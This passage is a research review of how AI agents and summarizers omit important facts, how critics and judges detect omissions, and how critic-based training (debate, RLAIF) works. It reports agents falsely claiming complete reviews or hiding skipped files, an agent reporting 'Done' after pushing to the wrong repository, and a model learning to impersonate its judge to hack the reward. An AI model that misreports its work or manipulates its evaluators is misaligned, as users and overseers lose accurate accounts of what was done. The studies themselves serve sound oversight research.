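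Leaving a file unread can be sensible, but agents disclosed doing so in only 19.6% of the incomplete runs. In 52.8%, they falsely claimed a complete review, and in 27.5%, they neither claimed one nor disclosed the gap. Smyth and colleagues call both behaviors misleading, and their combined share ranged from 59% of incomplete runs for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

Models with similar totals of misleading runs can mislead in very different ways. Claude Opus 5 falsely claimed a complete review in all of its misleading runs, so a penalty for false statements could in principle have caught every one. Grok-4.6 made a false claim in 10% of its incomplete runs and stayed silent about the gap in 66%, and the same penalty would miss all of the silent runs. Training against false claims alone is also risky, because an agent can avoid the penalty by staying silent about the gap instead.

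To test whether the gaps mattered, the researchers planted defects in the files. Agents missed 32.4% of the defects when they opened every file, 42.0% when they skipped files without mentioning it, 58.2% when they falsely claimed a complete review, and 76.8% when they admitted their gaps. Disclosure was therefore not a sign of better work, but it let the user know that someone still had to check the remaining files.

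These rates don't carry over to ordinary use. Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding, partly because simpler collections of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They also refined the tasks mainly against Claude Opus, which may have made that model look worse.

The figure is lower for a related problem in real conversations. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared a random sample of 435 work reports that agents had sent to developers with the records of the work. It found that 37.2% of the reports contained at least one claim that the record contradicted or didn't support. The study doesn't count pure omissions.

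The two problems overlap in practice, though. Yang and colleagues classified 339 claims from a separate set of cases in which the user challenged a claim and the agent admitted the error, and 69.3% of the claims overstated what the work had achieved. In one case, the agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". It had pushed to the wrong repository, so the change the user was waiting for never arrived. "Done" was false of the whole task but close to true of the steps the agent took. A critic could call the report false or point out that it omitted where the push went. The destination is more useful to the developer because it shows what to do next.

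The same cases give a rough idea of the time and frustration such reports cause. After a user challenged a report, resolving the problem took a median of three user messages and 5.6 minutes of recorded agent time, with averages of 4.3 messages and 12.7 minutes. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these exchanges, compared with 18% in other conversations. The sample includes only errors that a user noticed. The most harmful reports may be those that nobody questioned, which leave no follow-up to measure.

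Access to the record makes such claims easier to find. Yang and colleagues built a detector with GPT-6 Astra that checks each claim in a report against the earlier work, using their list of common errors. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims. The same model found 60% when it had the same record but only a general request to look for them. An omission critic will probably need similar guidance, although its job is harder because the omitted fact isn't in the text it examines.

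### Fixed questions and simulated readers

In each of these studies, somebody had settled what counted as important before the comparison began.

| Full source and message | Who chose the question | Who answered it |
|---|---|---|
| Company filing and 20 bullet points | Researchers: bear, neutral or bull | Two language models |
| Coding agent's record and reports | A model, from facts in the record | A language model |
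| Medical conversation and note | Researchers chose diagnosis; a model listed the conditions | A language model, with a check by three doctors |
| Review transcript and final response | Researchers: did the agent disclose unread files? | A program and a model judge |
| Developer's conversation and work report | Researchers: does the record support each claim? | Human annotators |

The 31.5% flip rate doesn't estimate how often a critic would succeed against the same summaries, because it is an average over documents for one fixed question, while a critic looks for the worst case within a task class. A bank deciding whether to lend to the company, or a supplier deciding whether to extend credit, might change its decision on filings where the stock market judgment stayed the same, so a critic could find more flips. On the other hand, many of the flips may be near-ties in which the reader loses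 almost nothing. The flip rate can't separate these from serious errors because the study assigns no utilities to the three labels. None of the designs measures regret, because none puts a value on what the reader loses, apart from the penalties in *MED-OMIT*, which are rough grades.

Using model readers could bias the results in either direction. An analyst who follows a company would often notice that a summary lacks the usual comparison with last year and would open the filing, whereas the decision models were instructed to use only the text provided. But a busy person may skim past a caveat that a model would take into account. Lee and colleagues leave comparison with human judgment to future work, and Xu and colleagues call for studies with human supervisors. Because the reader in training is normally a model too, the existing figures better indicate how often a critic would find something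 to penalize in training than how often people make worse decisions because of an omission.

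## Tests of critics: can models and people find what is missing?

Short reports omit plenty of decision-changing facts for a critic to find. The critic has to notice that a fact is absent, rank the absent facts by importance, and convince a judge. It can have one of these abilities without the others. For example, it might notice that the bridge message mentions neither the weight limit nor the colour of the railings, but then accuse the reporter of omitting the colour. Most of the available studies test one ability at a time, and several come from medicine, where omissions are a known problem.

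### Noticing an absence

Many doctors now use AI scribes, which draft a clinical note from a recorded consultation. In three published audits, omissions made up 54% to 86% of the errors in these notes. The usual safeguard is a second model that reads the transcript and the note and flags problems. Developers call this model an LLM judge, but it is a critic, because it looks for flaws itself instead of assessing flaws that someone else has alleged. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these judges notice omissions.

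For this, the researchers needed notes that they knew were missing a particular fact. They could not use clinicians' notes as the standard, because all 98 they examined differed from the transcript in at least one way that mattered. Instead, they extracted the facts from each transcript, corrected the note to match, and deleted one fact from a copy. In other copies, they added or altered a statement. About 44% of attempts to completely remove a fact failed, mostly because the note still contained it somewhere else or no longer read naturally.

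The team built eight checkers by combining three choices. The prompt either asked only whether the transcript supported the note or also asked whether anything important was missing. The checker gave either a yes/no verdict or a score from 0 to 10, and it answered either once or eight times. The main measure is how often a checker scores the flawed version of a note below the clean version, counting ties as half, so guessing gives 0.5. The eight checkers achieved between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content, but between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions.

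Even these figures overstate how well the checkers would do in practice, because nobody has a clean version of a real note to compare it with. The table shows three of the eight checkers, followed by two methods that work from a list of facts.

| Checker | Omissions, against clean twin | Added or altered content, against clean twin | Notes with an omission flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
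| Supported? Yes/no, asked once | 0.50 | 0.88 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Supported and complete? Yes/no, asked eight times | 0.59 | 0.87 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Supported and complete? Score, asked eight times | 0.63 | 0.94 | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Pipeline that checks facts one by one | 0.80 | 0.66 | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| One long call that lists facts, then checks them | 0.67 | 0.98 | 36.9% | 6.2% |

None of the eight was usable on single notes. The two that flagged the most omissions also flagged about a third of the perfect notes.

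Fox and colleagues argue that omissions are harder to detect because they leave no text for the model to compare with the transcript, whereas added statements do. This would explain why more insistent instructions helped little. One checker in commercial use had been given the instruction "omissions are NOT errors". Deleting this line left its omission score at chance (0.51, compared with 0.52 before), and telling it to report omissions raised the score only to 0.56. An automatic search for better prompts produced no gain that carried over to new notes. A checker from a second model family also scored far lower on omissions than on added content.

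Doctors may not share this weakness. In an earlier experiment that Fox and colleagues cite, doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught planted omissions about as often as planted factual errors. They did poorly on both, catching roughly a quarter to a third of each. The task was different, so this is only a loose comparison.

### Replacing the open question with a checklist

Checking the note for specific facts worked better than asking whether anything was missing. In Fox and colleagues' pipeline, a model first lists the clinically important facts, about 39 per note. It reads only the transcript, so the note can't influence the list. Another call drops facts that the transcript doesn't support or that duplicate others, and grades the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral. A checker then marks each fact as fully present, partly present or absent from the note, and a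 further check reviews the absent ones. Finally, a simple rule flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

This rule caught 24.6% of all omissions and 39.7% of the critical ones. Its flags also specify the missing fact, such as an allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin, as an omission critic's output must. The long single call in the last row of the table caught more omissions at about a tenth of the cost, but it returns only a score, so the reporter and the judge can't learn from it what is missing.

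The list of facts accounts for only part of the improvement. On a smaller set of notes, an ordinary checker scored 0.57 on omissions. Given the list but still asked for one overall score, it reached 0.63. With extra room to reason but no list, it scored 0.67, and with both it scored 0.70. A checker that had to give a separate verdict on each fact in a similar list reached 0.79 without any extra reasoning. An omission critic should therefore work through the full state fact by fact, however capable the underlying model is.

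Averaging the verdicts can easily lose this advantage. On average, the pipeline found 95% of the listed facts in clean notes and 93% in flawed ones, because one missing fact among 38 barely changes the average. A threshold on that average caught 7.6% of omissions, whereas the rule about critical facts caught 20.6% with the same verdicts and the same number of false alarms. This supports the omission penalty's focus on the single most damaging fact rather than on general completeness.

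A physician then reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary checker had reached opposite conclusions, without knowing which conclusion came from which system. The physician sided with the pipeline on all ten. That would be unlikely by chance, but the physician is one of the paper's authors, and ten notes chosen for disagreement are weak evidence of overall performance. The physician agreed less often with the severity grades. Of ten facts that had triggered the rule, the physician called only one critical in a blind review and six after a second look with more context, though all ten were clinically relevant.

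The pipeline flagged none of the 57 notes that had lost the main statement of a fact but still contained a restatement elsewhere. This is probably the right result for a message of a few sentences, because a message that states the weight limit anywhere hasn't omitted it. Missing these cases matters more in a long, structured document. In these notes, the restatement was nearly always under a different heading, where a doctor in a hurry might not look.

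False alarms on real notes are a more serious problem. On 261 notes from commercial scribes, the pipeline flagged 51.7% of those with a verified omission but also 22.4% of those that a review panel had cleared. Some of these false alarms may be omissions that the panel missed, and the pipeline correctly identified the verified omission in 34 of the 45 flagged notes that had one. Still, real notes leave out many things that nobody needs, and a threshold set on artificially complete notes doesn't transfer to them.

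False alarms also matter more as the reporter improves. Suppose the critic keeps its benchmark rates of 24.6% for detection and 2.7% for false alarms. If half of all messages omit something critical, about 90% of its flags are correct. If training reduces such omissions to one message in ten, only half of the flags are correct, and at one in fifty, about one in six. By then most of the penalties would fall on messages that omit nothing critical. A developer would have to measure the false-alarm rate again during training and require stronger evidence for each flag as omissions become rarer.

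### Summaries of long logs

The record of an AI agent's work can be much longer than a consultation transcript, with thousands of similar entries. In *What Can't Jev Decide?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a model called Jev on such records. Jev makes quick decisions inside AI agents by choosing from a list of options, without writing out any reasoning. Each test log recorded a user joining and leaving projects, mixed in with entries about other users. A one-line summary listed the user's current projects but sometimes left out the latest change.

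Jev accepted 91% of the correct summaries and rejected 62% of the outdated ones. It did far worse on the longest logs, which had 16,000 to 20,000 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words). When a summary omitted one of two updates, Jev rejected it at most 7% of the time. These summaries should have been easier to catch than summaries that were incomplete but true, because leaving out the update also made them false.

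Jev could still find the missing entry when asked about it directly. It correctly answered every question about what happened to the user on a particular day, even in the longest logs. It could also combine entries when the other users' entries were removed, and worked out the current projects correctly after as many as sixteen changes. With those entries left in, it did this only 61% of the time. As with the clinical notes, judging a summary against the whole record was harder than looking up a named fact.

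Qwen3.8-27B, a larger model that reasons before it answers, rejected 95% of outdated summaries, compared with 70% for Jev on logs of the same length. The researchers tested it only on logs of up to 8,000 tokens, so its performance on the longest logs is unknown. But the comparison suggests that a fast, cheap model is a poor choice of critic or judge when the full state is a log, even if it answers individual questions about that log perfectly.

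### Ranking what is missing

Once a critic works from a checklist, it will find far more absences than it can use, and it has to pick one.

Models don't agree on which facts are important unless they are given a definition of importance. When Fox and colleagues had two leading models grade the same clinical details without written criteria, the models' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.18, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. With a written rubric, kappa was 0.66, but that comparison used a different pair of models and different facts, so the rubric may not explain the whole difference. A rubric that defines a critical fact by its effect on a patient's care is a rough task class, and some such definition seems necessary before two critics will flag similar omissions.

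One alternative to a rubric is to look for signs of importance in the text itself. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, measure how strongly a summary depends on a particular fact in its source. Suppose a source says that nearly three quarters of primary schools are doing well. The method changes this to "nearly two thirds" and leaves the summary alone. A language model then calculates how probable the summary's words are, given each version of the source. If the summary repeats "nearly three quarters", the change should make it less probable. If it says only "a large share", the change should matter less. In symbols, the effect is

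Δ = ℓ(*S* given *X*) − ℓ(*S* given *X*′),

where *S* is the summary, *X* the original source, *X*′ the altered source, and ℓ the average logarithm of the probability of each token in the summary. A small Δ suggests that the summary omits the fact.

The researchers tested this on 80 pairs of meeting summaries, one with a given fact and one without, and averaged Δ over up to three replacements for each fact. The AUROC is the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen summary without its fact as more likely to omit it than a randomly chosen summary with its fact, and 0.5 is chance. Across four models the AUROC was 0.764 to 0.825, while the best method that only compared texts reached 0.640. When the researchers used replacements meant for other examples, the AUROC fell almost to chance, so the method responds to the right fact.

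But it also responds to wording. In one example, replacing "simple" with "straightforward" in the source reversed the order of the two summaries. After the researchers subtracted the effect of such paraphrases, the AUROC for a single replacement fell from 0.71–0.78 to 0.59–0.62. Twelve of the 80 pairs had construction errors, but leaving them out changed the results little.

More importantly for a critic, COVERAGE-TRACE doesn't choose which fact to test for. The researchers picked one in advance for each test and treat the choice as a separate problem. In the bridge example, the method could show that the message doesn't depend on the weight limit, but it would show the same for the green railings. It would be more useful to the judge, who has to decide whether the message already conveys the fact the critic says is missing.

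In hospitals, the summaries that doctors wrote before AI began writing them are another guide to which facts matter. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) uses the notes from 5,000 hospital admissions and the summary a clinician wrote of each stay. A language model labelled each of the 2.9 million sentences in the notes by whether the clinician's summary reflected it. The researchers then trained a smaller model to predict those labels. For a new admission, the trained model picks the 100 sentences that a clinician would most likely have used, and a language model checks which of them the AI-written summary omits.

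Two clinicians reviewed the ten top-ranked candidates for each of 25 AI-written summaries. At least one of them confirmed 56.4% of the candidates as meaningful omissions, and both confirmed 28.4%. When a language model judged importance instead, without learning from past summaries, the figures were 33.2% and 6.8%. This is good evidence that learning from past summaries can identify meaningful omissions better than a model's general judgment of importance.

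The two clinicians disagreed on 70 of OmitEHR's 250 candidates, which is half of those that either of them confirmed. They may have disagreed partly because they had to judge whether an omission was meaningful, which depends on what the reader of the summary has to do next, and nobody specified that. Lin and colleagues also included no facts that clearly belonged outside the summary, so we can't tell how readily the clinicians would have confirmed an irrelevant one.

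The study also does not show how many omissions the method missed. The limit of 100 sentences probably excludes many, because an average admission had more than 200 sentences that the labelling model counted as reflected in the clinician's summary. OmitEHR also learns from past summaries, so if clinicians habitually leave out a fact that the next doctor needs, it will rank that fact low.

TRACER, the system for detecting political half-truths, assesses how important an omitted fact is by looking at the conclusion that a claim invites. One claim in its test set was that utility bills were higher "under the Obama economy". Bills had risen, but TRACER took the claim to imply that Obama's policies were to blame. It found evidence that electricity prices had risen faster under his predecessor, and changed the verdict from true to half-true.

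Tang and colleagues added TRACER to an existing fact-checking system and tested the combination on 2,000 claims. It recognised 66.8% of the half-truths, up from 37.9%, and 55.3% of its half-true verdicts were correct, up from 53.7%. The F1 score, which combines the two measures, rose from 44.4 to 60.5.

The researchers also removed the step that tests whether each assumption behind the intended message matters to it. That version found half-truths about equally well, with an F1 score of 61.2, but it made more false accusations, and its average score across true, half-true and false claims dropped from 65.7 to 61.7. An omission critic without a relevance test would probably also make more false accusations.

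TRACER took its evidence from published fact-checks, so a journalist had already picked out the facts worth considering. A critic would lack this large advantage. TRACER also assumes that a claim has one clear message, which is reasonable for a campaign slogan but less so for an agent's report on a day of work.

COVERAGE-TRACE judges omissions against the source text, OmitEHR against past practice and TRACER against inferred intent, so they can flag different omissions in the same message. Suppose most people who wrote route messages in the past had car drivers in mind. A critic trained on those messages would rank the weight limit low, because cars can cross the bridge. A critic that inferred the writer meant "Route A is the better road" would rank it high, and would raise it even when the reader is a cyclist. Neither ranking would depend on whether this reader drives a truck. The omission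 penalty avoids both errors in principle by requiring the critic to name a decision, but the closest these experiments come to testing that requirement is a rubric about patient care.

### Convincing a judge

A critic that finds an important omission must still persuade the judge of it, ideally without persuading them of anything false. OpenAI began testing this with people in 2022. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to summarise some aspect of a text and to criticise such summaries. One story in their data featured a "king Steve", and the summary of its setting described a medieval kingdom. The critique was that the summary should have mentioned that the setting was a video game, a fact that changes how one understands everything else in the summary.

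People who could see the model's critiques reported about 50% more flaws than people who worked alone. The researchers also had writers produce deliberately misleading summaries, each with a particular intended flaw. People with the critiques found that flaw 50% more often. This is still some of the most direct evidence that a critic can help people recognize a misleading message, although the flaws included errors as well as omissions and most of the texts were short.

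People put in somewhat less independent effort when they had the model's help. They took about as many flaws from the model as unassisted people found in total. If the overall gain was 50%, they must have found only about half as many flaws on their own as unassisted people did. That works well as long as the critic covers every kind of flaw, but people may stop looking for the kinds it misses.

Saunders and colleagues also compared how well a model could recognise that an answer was flawed with how well it could explain the flaw. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but the researchers found no clear sign that the gap between recognising and explaining flaws was shrinking. A critic may therefore be able to tell that a message is misleading but fail to name the missing fact, so the reporter goes unpunished. The 2022 critics also had to write a critique even when the answer was perfect.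 A separate score estimated whether there was anything to criticise, which is one way to let an omission critic report that nothing is missing.

OpenAI's 2024 code critics found more bugs when they wrote longer critiques, but they also invented more bugs and raised more nitpicks. Requiring the critic to cite a line in the log should prevent most inventions, but not nitpicks, because trivial facts such as the colour of the railings are in the map data too. If the critic can list any number of omissions, it can include the weight limit in a long list and leave the judge to rank them. Limiting it to one fact per round, and penalising each rejected accusation, makes the critic do the ranking itself.

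The choice of judge also matters. In debate experiments reported in October 2026, people corrected their judgments through debate, but weaker AI models did not. This is a problem for the omission penalty because training requires far more rulings than people could give, and a weaker model is the obvious substitute. If that model's first ruling stays the same whatever the critic presents, the critic gets no more reward for a well-supported accusation than for a poor one, and the reporter has no incentive to change.

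The same problem can affect the model that stands in for the reader. Yang, Li and colleagues gave Jev a log together with an outdated summary and asked about the user's current projects. When the outdated answer was among the options, Jev chose it in 68% of cases with the shortest logs and 93% with the longest, although the log contained the correction. Its confidence was almost useless for detecting these errors. A reader model that behaves this way will keep choosing the action the original message supports, even after the critic adds the missing fact. The training program will then record no decision flip and apply no penalty, although a truck driver who heard about the weight limit would have turned around.

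Reader models can also change their decisions too easily, as the add-back tests with irrelevant facts showed. A developer therefore can't correct for their errors by assuming that they always understate or always overstate the harm.

Developers could sensibly leave the narrow factual checks to models. Even Jev is good at answering closed questions, such as whether the log contains the weight limit and whether the message mentions it. Whether the fact would change the reader's decision is harder to judge. That question needs at least a model that reasons before it answers, and people should rule on a random sample of the same cases. If people rule on 200 accusations, the developer can estimate how often the model agrees with them to within about 7 percentage points. The sample should include accusations that the model rejected, because a judge that never changes its decision will look excellent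 if people review only the accusations it accepted. People should also rule before they see the model's ruling, or they may rely on it, as participants in Saunders and colleagues' study seem to have relied on the critiques.

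## Training experiments: can a reporter learn from such a critic?

The critics in those tests read finished messages, and their findings did not affect how a model wrote the next one. Training would use those findings to change how the reporter writes. It would also reward the reporter for exploiting mistakes by the critic, the judge or the reader model, so a critic that does well in a test may stop working once a reporter learns from it. Nobody appears to have published a training run with the omission penalty itself, but researchers have tried several of its parts.

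### One training step

Before training, the developer fixes the task class, the utility scale, the length limit, the judge and the reader model. Each training step then runs as follows.

1. Sample a full state *s* from a collection of records.
2. Have the reporter write a group of messages about *s*, each within the length limit.
3. Show the critic *s* and one of the messages. The critic either passes or names a decision problem from the task class and a fact *f*, citing the line of *s* that supports *f*.
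4. Have the judge check that the line exists, that it supports *f*, and that the message doesn't already convey *f*. If any check fails, fine the critic and charge the reporter nothing.
5. If *f* passes, have the reader model choose an action from the message alone and again from the message plus *f*. Compute how much better the second action is in the actual state *s*, and subtract the effect of a placebo fact.
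6. If the result is positive, take λ times that amount from the reporter's ordinary reward for the message. Pay the critic the full amount, even when it is negative.
7. After doing this for every message in the group, update the reporter and the critic. Leave the judge and the reader model unchanged.

Step 2 uses a group of messages because a common training method, *group relative policy optimization*, scores each output against others written for the same input. Suppose the reporter writes four messages for the truck driver and only one mentions the weight limit. The penalties are 60, 60, 60 and 0, which average 45. If the ordinary rewards are equal, the message with the limit scores 45 above average and the others score 15 below, so the update makes the reporter more likely to mention the limit. If all four messages omit it, they all score the same and the reporter learns nothing from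 them, even though the critic was right about each one.

This happened when Vosoughi, Kasturi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to fill in checklists from chest X-rays for *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph*. In their first design, rewards were identical within more than half of the groups. They began discarding such groups and sampling new ones, but still only 2–4% of the groups for fractures, lung lesions and collapsed lungs gave the model something to learn from, compared with 42–48% for two common findings. The trained model almost never marked the rarest findings.

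An omission penalty would have the same weakness. If a reporter mentions a fact in one message out of a hundred, a group of 16 contains such a message only 15% of the time. The reporter would be slowest to learn to include the facts it almost never mentions.

### Questions in place of decisions

The earliest methods similar to this loop test a summary with questions instead of decisions. In 2018 and 2019, Kristjan Arumae and Fei Liu trained a summarizer to select passages from news articles, and rewarded it when the passages helped a model fill in blanks in sentences from a human-written summary. The method used the human summary to determine what mattered, so it needed one for every training article.

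*Learning to Summarize by Learning to Quiz* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes SummQ, a system in which some agents summarize a long document and others write a 30-question quiz about it. An examinee agent takes the quiz using only the summary, and its failures go back to the other agents as feedback for up to three rounds. Despite the title, no model's weights change. The agents are ready-made language models with different prompts, so feedback on one document has no effect on the next.

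To test the quiz, Wang and colleagues removed the agents that write, review and take it. On film scripts, this lowered ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with a human-written summary, from 39.3 to 34.3 with one agent in each role and from 41.6 to 39.5 with three. The quiz apparently helps, but removing it also removes a lot of general feedback.

SummQ's quiz writers gain nothing when a summary fails, so they are not really adversaries. The examinee's results also serve as feedback on the quiz, so the agents can respond to an unanswerable question by changing it. An omission critic would have no reason to change such a question, because its reward comes from facts that the message lacks.

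*MaxIM* (Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2026) trained a summarizer, but without an adversary. The summarizer reads a scientific paper in pieces of 500 tokens and keeps a running summary of at most 500 tokens. A frozen model then answers five multiple-choice questions from the summary alone. The frozen model gets 1 point for a right answer, loses a third of a point for a wrong one, and gets 0 for saying that it lacks the information.

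The final score doesn't tell the summarizer which of its many updates lost an important fact. MaxIM therefore adds a reward after each update, based on how much the current summary helps a scoring model predict the correct answers:

log *q*(*Y* given *z*) − log *q*(*Y* given no summary), averaged over the tokens of *Y*,

where *z* is the summary, *Y* is the target text and *q* is the scoring model's probability.

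On 338 new papers, the summarizer averaged 66.4% of the maximum score, compared with 54.4% for one trained only on the final score and 31.3% for one that was prompted but not trained. With 100 tokens, it scored 34.3%, slightly more than the prompted one scored with 500. So a model can learn to fill a short summary with what its reader needs, at least when it trains on the same kind of question it will face later.

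Rewarding prediction alone can lead the summarizer to invent claims, because a plausible claim may make the right answer more probable even if the paper never made it. Jeong and colleagues therefore added a second reward for summaries whose words become more probable given the previous summary and the new passage. Without this second reward, the score on papers dropped to 51.5%. In a separate test on conversations, the share of claims that contradicted the source rose from 4.3% to 6.5% without it. On papers, contradictions made up about 1% or less with or without the second reward. The omission penalty needs a similar safeguard, since a reporter can also avoid the penalty by falsely writing that Route A is closed.

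The weight of the extra rewards mattered too. Keeping them at full strength throughout training gave a score of 57.1%, while fading them out around the halfway point gave 66.4%. A developer might likewise have to vary λ during training. But MaxIM could drop its extra rewards safely because the final questions still tested for missing facts. If a developer faded out an omission penalty, training might no longer reward the reporter for including such facts.

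A critic has to outperform MaxIM. A developer who can write a representative set of questions can train on them directly, which is simpler than training a second model to search for omissions. The critic is worth training only if it finds important questions that the developer didn't think of.

### Training against a critic

Debate comes closer to the full loop because the critic also learns. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve competition-style math problems. The same model writes a solution as Alice and criticizes it as Bob. A weaker, frozen model acts as judge and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is right. If six votes favor Alice, she receives a reward of 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

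The comparison run used *reinforcement learning from AI feedback* (RLAIF), in which a model's verdicts supply the reward. The judge saw Alice's solution without any criticism, and Alice soon learned to manipulate the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained commentary that impersonated the judge or Bob. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell.

With Bob in the game, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and Alice's accuracy held up after peaking at 74.7%. The peak without Bob was 72.6%, and a model trained on the correct answers reached 77.3%. The stability matters more than the modest two-point gain, because without Bob, a developer who lacked the correct answers couldn't tell when to stop training.

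The critic, Bob, had to be trained too. In preliminary experiments with a frozen critic, debate did no better than the run without a critic. Versions that allowed a draw did no better either, which is a little worrying for an omission critic that may pass. Allowing it to pass should prevent false accusations, but it may also weaken the pressure on the reporter.

Bob's behavior also changed in unwanted ways. He conceded often at first and rarely by the end, even though his default instructions told him to confirm correct solutions. A prompt that asked for the strongest case against Alice led to the same behavior, so the reward evidently outweighed the instructions. He learned to point out steps Alice had skipped, but also to quibble about the wording of problems, such as whether the numbers should be real or complex. These quibbles rarely won a majority, but they sometimes won a vote or two,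 and Bob was rewarded for each vote. Rewarding an omission critic only for majority rulings would remove that incentive, though nobody has tested this.

Kenton and colleagues also trained Bob on the correct answers. He learned to classify solutions accurately as right or wrong when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the frozen judge of the truth. An omission critic could likewise find the missing fact but fail to convince the judge of it.

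In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested whether a critic can improve the reward before any model is trained on it. On programming problems and visual logic puzzles, a strong model proposed an answer and argued for it, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker judge ruled. The study scored the judge by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong answers. The critic raised this score by 14 to 16 points under the main prompts for three of the five pairs of models, and made no detectable difference for the other two.

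In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to repeat the criticism instead of checking it. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could check both conditions with little effort before training.

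These critics were free to agree and were not rewarded for objecting. They made the judge accept fewer wrong answers without making it reject many more right ones. Bob also conceded at first, but training largely stopped this. Good results from an untrained critic are therefore weak evidence of how well the same critic will work after thousands of rounds in which it is rewarded for objecting.

The two studies also differ on whether a reply from the accused helps. Elasky and colleagues found that later rounds of argument made no measurable difference. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, a rebuttal from Alice did not help with the standard judge, but it kept a deliberately weakened judge reliable for longer. The omission loop could probably start without a reply from the reporter and add one if the judge proves easy to fool.

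### Turning good critiques into lessons

A penalty marks the reporter's message as bad without showing it a better one. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) use critiques to give a model better answers to learn from. A strong model answers a question, a weaker model criticizes the answer, and the strong model revises it. The researchers keep a critique only if the revised answer is correct and a second check finds the critique relevant and useful. They then train the strong model, without the critique, to give each next token the same probability it would give if the critique were in its context.

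This method may suit facts that the reporter almost never mentions. It doesn't need a message in the group that happens to mention the fact, because the critique shows the model what to change.

On 121 held-out science questions, average accuracy rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the end of training. On a test of following instructions, average accuracy rose from 61.6% to 68.7% and stayed there. Jin and colleagues picked the best points in training using the same questions they report the gains on, so the science result in particular may be partly luck.

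For omissions, the equivalent filter would keep the critic's fact only if it is relevant and leads the reader to the best action given the full state. It would keep the weight limit for a heavy truck but reject it for the rented 2.5-tonne truck. Using this filter requires knowing which action is best, just as Jin and colleagues had to know the correct answers.

### Changes of mind that should not count

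A critic shouldn't earn a reward for every decision flip, because some flips, like the rented truck's detour, leave the reader worse off. Han, Wang and colleagues faced the same problem in *Counterfactual Self-Evolving Agents for Evidence-Grounded Reasoning* (2026). In their system, a proposer model writes hypothetical changes to a case, and a second, frozen model reads them and then reconsiders the original case.

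In one example, the second model estimated an 85% chance of death for a hospital patient with severe acidosis (a dangerous excess of acid in the blood). The proposer then generated a question about whether the acidosis might come from a reversible metabolic problem rather than continuing shock. The second model lowered its estimate to 14%, and the patient survived. A similar suggestion could just as easily lead the model to abandon a correct prediction.

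Han and colleagues write the effect on accuracy as

change in accuracy = P(wrong → right) − P(right → wrong).

Suppose a critic's facts correct 30 decisions out of 100 and spoil 20. A rule that counts flips rewards all 50, although the net gain is only 10 correct decisions. A critic that corrects 25 and spoils none has a net gain of 25 but receives half the reward.

Their system therefore has a separate gate that controls whether the new context may change the decision. Ideally, it would let the context through only when

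κ₊ · *b* > κ₋ · *h*,

where *b* is the probability of correcting a wrong decision, *h* is the probability of spoiling a right one, and κ₊ and κ₋ are the values of the gain and the loss. In the bridge case, a correction saves 60 minutes and a mistaken detour costs 10. If *p* is the probability that the limit really applies to this truck, the gate should pass the fact on when 60*p* > 10(1 − *p*), so when *p* is more than one in seven. This is the same threshold at which the driver himself would switch to the detour. Han and colleagues don't claim that the gate they built estimates these probabilities accurately.

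The proposer's reward follows the same idea. It is positive when the second model corrects a wrong answer or keeps a right one, and negative when the second model spoils a right answer or stays wrong. When the researchers increased the proposer's training examples from 400 to 533 in a test on medical diagnoses, the entire gain came from learning when to leave a decision alone. Both versions led to 36 corrections, but the version trained on 533 examples no longer spoiled any correct answers.

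Unlike this proposer, an omission critic must cite true facts, not hypothetical ones. When a program can compute the best action in the actual state, steps 5 and 6 of the training loop already do what the gate does, because a critic that causes a mistaken detour loses 10. A separate gate would be more useful when nobody knows the best action. Han and colleagues computed their training reward from known answers, so their results don't show how to train a critic in that situation.

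### Charging for every omission

A developer could also drop the critic and give the reporter a fixed penalty for everything it leaves out. Vosoughi and colleagues tried this with their X-ray checklists. Their writer model sees a chest X-ray and fills in a checklist of up to 12 findings. A frozen checker sees the checklist, but not the X-ray, and decides whether it supports a sentence from a radiology report. The writer gets a reward of 1 if the checker's verdict matches the label that a program extracted from the report, and 0 otherwise. The writer never sees the sentence, like a reporter that doesn't have its reader's questions in advance.

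The researchers measured the results on pairs of X-rays whose labels differ on only one finding, using a sentence that fits one X-ray and contradicts the other. The score is the share of fitting sentences that the checker accepts plus the share of contradictory ones that it rejects, minus 1, so a checklist that ignores the X-ray scores 0. On new patients, training raised this score by 12.6 percentage points under a rule-based check and by 11.8 under a medical model, neither of which was used in training. This is fairly direct evidence that a model can learn to write better messages from a frozen reader's verdicts on questions the model never sees. The result is only a partial success, because the study couldn't rule out an unacceptable rise in false alarms under the medical model.

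Training also changed how many findings the writer left out. The reward treated any unmentioned finding as absent, so leaving one out brought no extra penalty. The untrained model listed 10.4 of the 12 findings on average. After three training runs that differed only in their random seed, the averages were 7.6, 10.7 and 11.9. A different model trained in the same way ended up listing a single finding.

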